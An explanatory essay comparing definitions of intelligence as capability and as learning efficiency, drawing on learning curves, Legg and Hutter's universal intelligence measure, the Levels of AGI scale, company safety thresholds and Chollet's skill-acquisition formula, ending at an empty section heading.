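# Measuring intelligence by capability or by speed of learning

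## Capability, data and time on a learning curve

People judge the intelligence of a person, animal or machine by at least three measures: what it can do now, how few examples it needed to learn this, and how soon it learned it. When two people practise at about the same pace, the one who needs fewer examples also learns sooner, and people seldom separate these last two measures in everyday speech. An artificial intelligence (AI) system can practise in thousands of copies at once, so it may need far more practice than a person and still learn sooner. Anyone who compares AI systems with people therefore needs a separate word for each measure.

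Capability is how well a system performs a task at a given moment, regardless of how it acquired that ability. Skill is capability at one task. Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how few examples, trials or interactions a learner needs to reach a given capability. Wall-clock learning rate is how much capability a learner gains per hour or day of real time.

A learning curve is a graph with capability on the vertical axis, for instance the percentage of test questions that a learner answers correctly. The horizontal axis shows either the number of examples the learner has seen or the hours since it began. If the axis shows examples, the curve gives sample efficiency as the number of examples needed to reach a chosen level of capability, with fewer examples meaning a more efficient learner. If it shows hours, the slope of the curve is the wall-clock learning rate.

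Psychologists drew these curves long before computer scientists did. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus described how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, uses a stricter version, which Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, set out. Researchers draw a number of examples at random, train the program on them and measure its average error on cases it has never seen. They repeat this with many other random draws of the same size, take the average, and then do it all again with a larger number of examples. Ebbinghaus tested recall of the same syllables his subject had studied; the machine-learning curve measures performance on new material. (Its vertical axis usually shows error, so a good curve falls. Turned upside down, it shows capability.)

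Viering and Loog also warn that the term "learning curve" causes confusion. Many neural network researchers use it for a graph of error against the number of training steps, which Viering and Loog call a training curve. Because a program may go over the same examples repeatedly during training, this graph cannot show how many different examples the program needed.

A single number rarely sums up a whole learning curve. One learner may do better after a few examples and another after many, so that their curves cross, and which one is more sample-efficient then depends on the level of capability at which they are compared. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) also collects cases in which more data made a program worse at handling new examples. Any claim about sample efficiency should therefore come with the task and the level of capability it refers to. Claims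 about capability also need a stated task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current AI systems as "jagged", very good at some difficult tests and poor at some basic tasks, and a curve for one task is no guide to the next.

### Pages typed and weeks passed

In many laboratory experiments, it hardly matters whether the horizontal axis shows time or number of trials, because the subject works through trials at a steady pace. The abstract of *On the form of learning curves* (1962), a psychology paper, treats practice time and number of trials as interchangeable. Outside the laboratory, the choice of axis can change the shape of the curve, as the psychologist L. L. Thurstone found when he studied typing students at a business school in Pittsburgh.

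The students took a four-minute typing test every week for about seven months. Thurstone (1919), in *The Learning Curve Equation*, first meant to plot their speed against weeks of instruction. He then noticed how unevenly they worked during practice hours. Against the calendar, an idle student looks like a slow learner. He plotted speed against the number of pages each student had typed instead, and fitted this equation:

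Y = L(X + P) / (X + P + R)

Y is typing speed and X is the number of pages typed since the course began. L is the speed that the student would approach with unlimited practice. P is the student's experience before the course, expressed as an equivalent number of pages typed. A larger R means that the student approaches L more slowly. When X + P equals R, Y is half of L, so R is the number of pages, including earlier experience, that the student needs to reach half of L.

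For the average of 51 students, L was 216 words in four minutes, P was 19 pages and R was 129 pages. On the fitted curve, the typical student reaches half the limit after 110 pages of the course and 80% of it after about 497. The same student can therefore look quick or slow depending on the level chosen, so a measure of learning speed has to state that level.

The same scores had what Thurstone called "an entirely different appearance" when plotted against weeks. Progress per page was fastest at the start and then slowed, but progress per week sped up until students reached about 70 words in four minutes, close to the third of the limit at which his equation predicts the slowdown. This happened because the students took in more examples per week as they improved. A student who types 100 words in four minutes can fill nearly four times as many pages in a session as a beginner who types 27.

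Thurstone also found that the students with the highest predicted limits tended to have the largest R, with a correlation of 0.75. Those who would end up fastest apparently needed more pages to approach their best. Some of this correlation may come from the fitting, because a high limit with a large R fits a short, nearly straight record about as well as a lower limit with a small R. He also selected his sample, dropping 20 of 83 students for irregular attendance and another 12 because their scores were erratic or did not follow the usual shape. He claimed that shape for only about four in five typists.

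### Two learners

Thurstone's students differed in how much they practised, but only within a limited range. Machines can differ from people, and from one another, by factors of thousands. Suppose two learners, A and B, start from nothing on the same task. A reaches 80% after 1,000 examples and B after 10. They also differ in experience rate, the number of examples a learner takes in per unit of real time, counting all copies that learn together. A sees 1,000 examples an hour and B sees one.

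| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to reach 80% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Experience rate (examples per hour) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Hours needed to reach 80% | 1 | 10 |

Suppose learner A needs 100 times as much data as learner B to reach the same capability, but gets there in a tenth of the time. On a graph of capability against number of examples, B reaches that level far earlier than A. When the same two learners are plotted against hours instead, A gets there first.

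A doesn't have to process each example faster than B. It could consist of 1,000 copies of one program, each of which sees one example an hour, as B does, and shares what it has learned with the other copies.

A's lead depends on a plentiful supply of examples. If only one new example arrives each day, B needs ten days and A needs 1,000, which is nearly three years. If only 500 examples exist, A may never reach 80%. A data-scarce domain is a field where the examples a learner needs do not exist or cannot be produced quickly.

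The phrases "learns fast" and "learning speed" are therefore ambiguous. They can refer to the slope against examples, which favours B, or the slope against hours, which favours A. If we judge the learners' intelligence by learning speed, the two slopes rank them in opposite orders. If we judge it by capability, they tie, because both curves end at the same height.

### What a learner brings with it

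For simplicity, both learners in the example started from nothing, but real learners never do. A learner's prior is what it brings to a task before its first example, and it may come from evolution, design or earlier learning. If B had spent the previous year on a nearly identical task, learning from ten examples would be much less impressive.

Lashley (1915) observed that human adults bring a vast stock of habits to an experiment, which may affect their learning in unknown ways. Thurstone tried to measure that stock with P. In his fitted equation, P is 19 pages, although his students had typed nothing for the course on the first day. As a check, he tested ten other students who had never used a typewriter. They averaged 27 words in four minutes, which is where the fitted curve begins.

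In Thurstone's equation, earlier practice shifts the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. A prior can also change the shape by making the learner better at learning. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unsigned draft essay from about 2024, argues that in artificial networks, knowledge put in beforehand gives a head start, while the learning procedure sets the slope. The same distinction matters for humans. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web essay, considers the suggestion that people are born with something like a trained language model in their DNA, and argues that they more likely inherit an ability to learn language than a store of linguistic information. Such an ability would steepen the curve even for languages that none of the child's ancestors spoke.

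### How a language model learns

This argument is mainly about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network, and they store what the model learned in training. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post of August 2025, gives 1.8 trillion as the best public estimate of the number of parameters in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

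Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely next time. This process repeats over and over on text from across the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The amount of calculation used to train or run a system is called its compute. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to the August 2025 post. A developer that got through ten trillion tokens in a hundred days would have an experience rate of more than a million tokens a second.

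Developers then refine the pretrained model. In fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller set of worked examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to outputs that earned a reward. The reward may come from human judgments or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer.

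The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data. The developer uses compute to run hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, keeps the good ones and trains the model to produce more like them. The method works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution, so it depends on the prior from earlier training. It also yields little information per attempted task, which *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* estimates at roughly one bit, success or failure. Learning at that rate is tolerable when an attempt takes seconds but very slow when it takes a month.

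Pretraining makes it hard to count a model's examples fairly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which a stronger model had written for the purpose. Such a model looks like an efficient learner if the count starts at fine-tuning, but counting from the start of pretraining adds trillions of tokens. Both counts are correct, but the first measures how much data it took to improve a pretrained model, and the second how much it took to train the model from scratch.

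A model can still adapt after training, through in-context learning. A user might paste in three invoices in a company's house style and ask for a fourth. The model follows the pattern in its input, with no change to its parameters. People disagree about whether this counts as learning. The August 2025 post raises the possibility that examples in the input only help the model retrieve what it already learned in training. The unsigned draft goes further and calls in-context learning quick pattern-matching on past experience. It argues that the ability depends heavily on the training text, since a model trained only on ten-token documents could not handle one of 10,000 tokens.

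Capability can also rise after training with no new examples. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they have more compute for those steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to refinement after pretraining and to extra compute at the time of use. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become a better learner.

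A model's parameters are normally fixed after release. Developers issue updates, often by further fine-tuning, and connect models to databases of recent facts, but between updates the parameters stay the same however many conversations the model has. Some products save notes from one conversation and add them to the next, but only as more input text. A correction given on Monday therefore affects a language model's answers on Friday only if a person or program puts it back into the input, whereas an employee would usually remember it.

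## Intelligence as what a system can do

Many AI researchers define intelligence as capability across a wide range of tasks. The range matters because a machine can be superb at one thing and useless at everything else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers intervened. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this contrast in building a mathematical definition of intelligence that researchers still cite and argue about.

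### Universal intelligence

Put informally, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and it deals with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and then chooses an action. The reward defines the goal. In a game, for instance, there might be a reward only for winning, and the agent has to find out for itself how to win. The formula is:

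Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, from the first cycle to the last.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
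- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests also favour simple explanations. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the next.

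Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because chess is a single environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would earn little reward in any other. A crude program that records which actions have led to high reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher because it does fairly well in many simple environments.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore developed an approximation for practical testing. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting.

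### Why the ranking depends on the horizon

The formula has no separate term for learning. It doesn't restrict how an agent works inside, so even a giant lookup table of prepared answers could score well. Learning counts indirectly, because V adds up reward over the whole interaction, and an agent that starts out ignorant misses out on reward until it works out what to do.

Suppose a task gives one point for each right answer. An expert is right 90% of the time and never improves. A learner scores nothing for the first 20 steps, then gets every answer right.

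| Steps | Fixed expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 200 | 180 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 980 |

The learner loses 20 points once, whereas the expert keeps losing one point in every ten steps. Which does better therefore depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which we add up the points. Legg and Hutter give a similar example, in which one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle and another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, before it earns 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles the explorer trails by 36 points to 90, and it catches up only at cycle 640.

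A common way to handle this is discounting, which makes later rewards worth less by multiplying their value by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each further step into the future. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, the fixed expert in the table scores 0.9 whatever γ is, and the learner scores γ^20. If γ is 0.95, which amounts to looking about 20 steps ahead, the learner scores 0.36, far below the expert. If γ is 0.995, or about 200 steps, the learner scores 0.905, slightly above the expert.

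Legg and Hutter dropped discounting and capped the total reward in each environment at 1, because they did not want a definition whose results depend on a number the user picks. If an environment gives 1/100 of a point per right answer for 100 steps, the expert scores 0.90 and the learner 0.80. If it gives 1/1,000 of a point per right answer for 1,000 steps, the learner scores 0.98 and the expert 0.90. This change removes the adjustable number, but each environment now has its own horizon, and the weights determine how much the short and long ones count.

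They had learning in mind from the start. They say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time scale. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may only be drawing on experience, and blind trial and error may be enough to solve it eventually. They conclude that intelligence seems to lie in adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

"Quickly" here means in few cycles. An agent that needs few cycles to learn loses little reward, so the formula favours sample efficiency. Elapsed time does not affect the score, so an agent that takes a year over each action scores the same as one that chooses the same actions in a second each.

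### Results divided by resources

The formula also leaves out the resources an agent uses to reach its decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, took these into account in October 2008 when he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering events towards a preferred outcome, and its power depends on how rare outcomes at least as good are among all possible outcomes. Reaching the best 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits of optimisation, since 1,024 is two to the power of ten. "Cross-domain" means that the system can also do this in fields that are new to it. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to build both by watching them.

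According to a summary of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* on the forum LessWrong, intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of optimisation that went into the system beforehand. Without this division, natural selection would look as intelligent as a human engineer. In a follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky argues that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments would far outdo biology.

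The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by "resources" makes little sense. He recommended a production function, an equation that relates a system's output on a task to each of its inputs and features. Yudkowsky partly agreed. If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second may well have the better design. He admitted that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another only if it does better with the same resources.

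Such an ordering leaves learners A and B from the previous section unranked. B does better if both get ten examples, but A does better if both get one hour. To choose between them, we would have to know whether examples or time is scarce.

### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, turned this loose idea into a scale. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them, starting with "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". The scale therefore rates a machine by what it can do, regardless of whether it thinks or understands as people do. They argue that capabilities are much easier to measure and matter more for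 judging a machine's impact.

The scale combines performance with generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. These are the levels above "no AI", with the top two as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise them in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*:

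| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

An AI must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to earn that level as a general system, so excelling in a few fields does not raise its rating. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed chatbots such as ChatGPT at level 1, although they judged the best of them Competent at short essays and simple code.

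Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality, but their levels don't limit how many examples a system may use to learn a task. A system that needs a million examples can therefore receive the same rating as one that needs five.

The scheme also divides systems into just two groups, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this division and propose five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

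### Intelligence as economic value

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues approve of the definition's focus on results and its use of economic value as a measure. But they doubt that it captures all of intelligence, because artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price.

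Morris and colleagues also distinguish the ability to do a job from actually doing it in the economy. Suppose an AI system could diagnose patients better than most doctors, but the law reserved diagnosis for humans. The system would get no credit on a test based on the share of work that AI has taken over. Because that result would depend as much on the law as on the system's ability, Morris and colleagues prefer to judge a system by its potential.

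Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks this claim against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing human labour, and definitions based on learning efficiency did not support it. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exercise is more useful as an illustration of the disagreement than as a measure of it.

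### Capability thresholds in safety policy

AI companies also use capability to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the two thresholds. A model with High capability could make already known routes to severe harm more dangerous, while one with Critical capability could open up routes that have never existed before.

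The self-improvement category concerns how fast AI research might advance. According to the newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High in this category when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer". Even this threshold depends on what the model contributes, not on how much data it took to train.

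Companies act on these thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, took a similar approach in the first version of its safety policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic has since revised the policy substantially, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has main sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports. GovAI adds that such company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

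Capability is a suitable measure for assessing a model's risk because developers can test it before release and because harm follows directly from what the model can do. A hospital suffers the same damage from a cyberattack whether the model behind it learned from a thousand examples or a trillion.

A test measures only what a model can do when it is tested, with the tools and compute the testers allow. This is less of a problem if the model's parameters stay fixed after release. A model that kept learning could score below a threshold in March and cross it by June, so its developer would need to know how fast it learns as well as how well it performs.

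### The argument from effects

The reasoning behind these policies also supports a general argument for measuring intelligence by capability:

1. We mainly want to know how intelligent a system is so that we can predict its effects on the world.
2. Those effects depend on what the system can do.
3. Two systems that can do the same things will have the same effects, however they learned to do them.
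4. A useful measure of intelligence should therefore track capability and ignore how the system learned.

Not everyone shares the purpose in premise 1. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) points out that any appeal to usefulness assumes an answer to who and what the system should be useful for. An engineer trying to build a better system, for example, may care more about how it works than about its current scores. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects that definitions based on performance or economic value give researchers no clear direction on what to build. This objection is fair when a definition is meant to guide research, but it matters little to a regulator deciding whether a product is dangerous.

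Premise 2 needs a qualification. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. They also want evaluators to measure response speed, because a correct answer is often useful only if it comes in time. Neither point makes how the system learned relevant.

Premise 3 is the most vulnerable. It is hard to deny if "the same things" covers every task the systems could meet, but evaluators only test a sample. To predict how a system will do on the rest, they have to assume something about how its abilities are related, and how it acquired them is relevant evidence. A student who has memorised last year's exam answers may get the same mark on that exam as one who understands the subject, but will do worse on next year's. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly objects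 that developers can produce skill just by supplying enough data. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends keeping test questions private for a similar reason, because a system that has already seen the solutions may do well without being generally intelligent.

People's experience with one another is a poor guide to how an AI model's behaviour carries over from one task to another. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that our intuitions about this are badly wrong because AI models lack some of the mental processes that underlie human performance.

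Defenders of the capability view can reply that this calls for broader tests, including tests of how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks. Legg and Hutter's formula and the Levels of AGI both include learning in this way. But a test of learning has to limit the number of examples or the amount of time, and the result may depend on that limit, as it did for the expert and the learner.

### One number for an uneven profile

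Legg and Hutter's formula produces a single number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one scale. To calculate an overall score, someone has to sort tasks into types, decide how much each type counts and combine the results. Other choices would be just as plausible and could reverse the ranking.

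Suppose system P scores 90 in programming and 30 in reading diagrams, while system Q scores 60 and 58. With equal weights, P wins by 60 to 59. If reading diagrams counts for 60% of the total, Q wins by 58.8 to 54.

In their view, using humans as the standard does not solve the problem, because human abilities are also uneven. People acquire language easily but have very limited working memory and cannot detect electric fields in water. IQ tests do not help either, because IQ scores at best correlate with certain other abilities in humans, and that correlation need not hold for a language model.

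Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. One absurd mistake therefore does not prove that a system lacks broad ability, any more than optical illusions prove that humans are stupid. A brilliant result in one field does not prove broad ability either. They still define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, so they accept that capability is what to measure and object only to reducing it to one number.

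Averages can also mislead people who use AI at work. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) shows how a model can be very good on average but hard to use productively if its users cannot tell which tasks it will get wrong. It cites a field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

Legg and Hutter partly answer the charge that weights are arbitrary by basing theirs on the length of computer programs rather than on human taste. That length depends on the kind of computer that runs the programs. They reply that switching to another computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length, and that this number is small for any reasonable choice. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of ten bits can still change the weight about a thousandfold.

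*A Definition of AGI* (2025), which assesses AI systems in ten areas of cognition, also finds that their abilities are highly uneven. It argues that intelligence can still be studied systematically, because separate scores can show specific weaknesses, such as the systems' inability to keep learning.

Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Levels of AGI, propose a profile in place of a single rating. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and learning. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of adults the system outperforms, using a sample with at least an upper secondary education. A profile shows weaknesses that an average would hide, but it still measures systems against humans, and a single score for reasoning can hide uneven performance within reasoning. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the existing tests for several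 faculties, including learning, which makes the profile hard to complete at present.

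## Intelligence as how efficiently a system learns

Some psychologists and AI researchers define intelligence by how well a system learns. This idea dates back to at least 1921, when the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium in which psychologists defined intelligence and explained how they would measure it. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", a phrase *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) quotes from a later handbook. Walter Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or to profit from experience. Neither definition specifies whether to measure learning by the number of trials or hours a person needs.

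Two other contributors raised problems that this approach still faces. Edward Thorndike thought it probably unwise to spend much time sharply separating a person's intelligence from other qualities, including how much the person knows, but measuring the ability to learn requires separating it from knowledge somehow. Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests on a particular scale, and measuring the ability to learn also requires some test.

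The psychologist Raymond Cattell later built this separation into a theory that distinguishes fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. AI researchers divided along similar lines. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that a machine could acquire skills by learning, much as a child does. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, a definition that does not mention learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) recounts this history, sides with the learning view and expresses it as a formula.

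### Why skill can mislead

Chollet's argument has four steps:

1. A system's skill at a task depends on its priors and its experience, as well as on its power to generalise, which is its ability to handle situations unlike those it has met before.
2. A developer can supply priors or experience without limit.
3. With enough of either, a system can become highly skilled while generalising very little.
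4. Skill alone therefore doesn't reveal how well a system generalises, and so doesn't reveal how intelligent it is.

An engineer can supply priors by working out how to solve one type of IQ question and writing the method as a program. The program will answer such questions correctly, but its answers come from the engineer's thinking.

To show what experience can do, Chollet describes a lookup table that stores situations with the right action for each. Given a new situation, the table finds the most similar stored one and returns its action. It generalises only slightly, and more data doesn't make it generalise better. But if a developer can generate unlimited examples, as in a video game, the table will always contain a close match and can master the game.

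OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people below champion level took only days to find reliable ways to win. The program could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

With people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using general abilities that also help people learn many other skills. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence each time a machine masters something new. In his view, the program's skill reflects the intelligence of the researchers who wrote it.

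He accepts that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. A clinic that only wants software to read one kind of scan accurately can test exactly that. His argument applies to systems that must cope with situations that neither they nor their developers have encountered. He calls this ability developer-aware generalisation, because it excludes anything the developers prepared for.

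### The formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He attributes intelligence to the learner, or "intelligent system", and skill to the "skill program" it produces. For example, the learner might be an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program would then be a trained network with fixed parameters.

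For each task in the scope, the system earns this score, and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks:

ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E), summed over every curriculum C that brings the system to skill θ

- The scope is the set of tasks on which we judge the system. To measure human-like intelligence, Chollet would choose tasks that matter to people.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at the task, and ω reflects how much we value reaching it. ω also puts scores from different tasks on a common scale.
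- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training. p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. Curricula that leave the system below θ add nothing, so unreliable learners lose points.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, which measures how far the test departs from the training.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system has before training starts.
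- E stands for experience, the amount of relevant new information that the system receives in training.

Chollet defines the last three quantities, GD, P and E, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Legg and Hutter use the same measure to weight environments. For Chollet, the "solution" to a task is the shortest program that reaches skill θ, and each of the three quantities is a proportion of that program's length.

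GD is the share of the solution still missing after combining the shortest program that handles every training situation perfectly with whatever the system knew at the start. (Chollet's text calls GD the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) If the shortest program that worked in training also works in the test, GD is zero.

Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In training, a system sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "true", but it fails on the test point −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Chollet concludes that being ready for an uncertain future requires giving up some simplicity, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights favour agents that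 prefer the simplest explanation.

E measures information, which the number of examples only roughly indicates. Suppose a curriculum has 100 steps and a fast learner absorbs all it needs in the first ten. The other 90 contain nothing new for that learner, so they don't count. For a slow learner that needs all 100, every step counts, even if the steps repeat the same facts. E can therefore be greater than 1, unlike P and GD.

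Deep Blue scores close to zero on this measure. Its programmers built in its chess ability, so P is close to 1 and it has almost nothing left to work out.

### Equal skill, unequal experience

In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) define the more intelligent of two agents as the one that needs less experience, knowledge or built-in advantage to reach the same proficiency at a new task. They give the example of chimpanzees, which can learn sign language, but much more slowly than humans do.

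Learners A and B from the first section show how the formula works. We assume that each starts with a fifth of the solution, that GD is 0.5 for both, and that ω × θ is 1. To keep the sum simple, we also assume that every example carries relevant new information equal to 0.08 of the solution, though real examples would vary.

| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Final skill | 80% | 80% |
| Examples needed | 1,000 | 10 |
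| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 80 | 0.8 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.5 / 80.2 = 0.006 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |

B scores about 80 times as high as A. The gap might be wider in practice, because A's larger set of examples would probably make more of the test familiar and so lower A's GD.

A finished in one hour and B in ten, but the formula doesn't include elapsed time. The result is the same whether A practises as one program for 1,000 hours or as 1,000 copies for one hour, because the total experience is equal.

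Chollet deliberately leaves time out of his definition. He lists other kinds of efficiency that a definition could include: the computation needed to train a system or run the resulting program, the time needed to produce that program, the energy used, and the risk the system takes while it learns. He sets these aside because he thinks efficient use of information is the most useful target for AI research, and he suggests adding them as extra terms where they matter. An extra term could change the ranking. In the example above, subtracting 0.06 for each hour of training would put A ahead of B.

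ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a series of tests based on Chollet's paper, bases its definition of AGI on his definition of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize considers automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill by supplying more priors and data. A system that had learned every office job from millions of examples could meet the economic standard but fail ARC Prize's, while an untrained system that learned as efficiently as a person would meet only ARC Prize's.

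ARC Prize also summarises Chollet's definition as a question about how "quickly" a learner acquires new skills, and Juliani and colleagues use the same word. Taken literally, "quickly" would favour learner A. Chollet does call intelligence a rate, but he means skill gained per unit of information, not per hour.

### A formula that nobody can calculate

The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich (2024) examines the mathematics in *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue with a former student. His first objection is that the result, like Legg and Hutter's weights, depends on which programming language or computer one assumes. Suppose that 1 bit of a 100-bit solution is still missing after training, which makes GD 1/100. In a language that adds a million bits to each length, GD becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1, so changing only the language moves the task from nearly the easiest possible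 to nearly the hardest.

The student suggests choosing one language with as little built into it as possible. Gurevich, whose example is extreme, agrees that this would work in principle. But he points out that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. He also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formula, and concludes that the mathematics serves as inspiration and the approach doesn't really depend on it. He still finds it hard to deny that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence.

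Chollet can reply that he offered the formula as a guide for research, and that researchers could look for approximations they can calculate. For example, he proposes estimating a task's generalisation difficulty from how well a large sample of people do on it.

Researchers can also compare two systems without the full formula. Chollet recommends giving systems with similar priors the same tasks and target skill level. The one that needs less experience is more intelligent. In practice, this means counting examples, which is a crude substitute for counting information because a system learns less from 1,000 nearly identical photographs than from 1,000 varied ones. Gurevich's objection therefore weakens exact scores more than it weakens rankings made under these conditions.

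### Which tasks count

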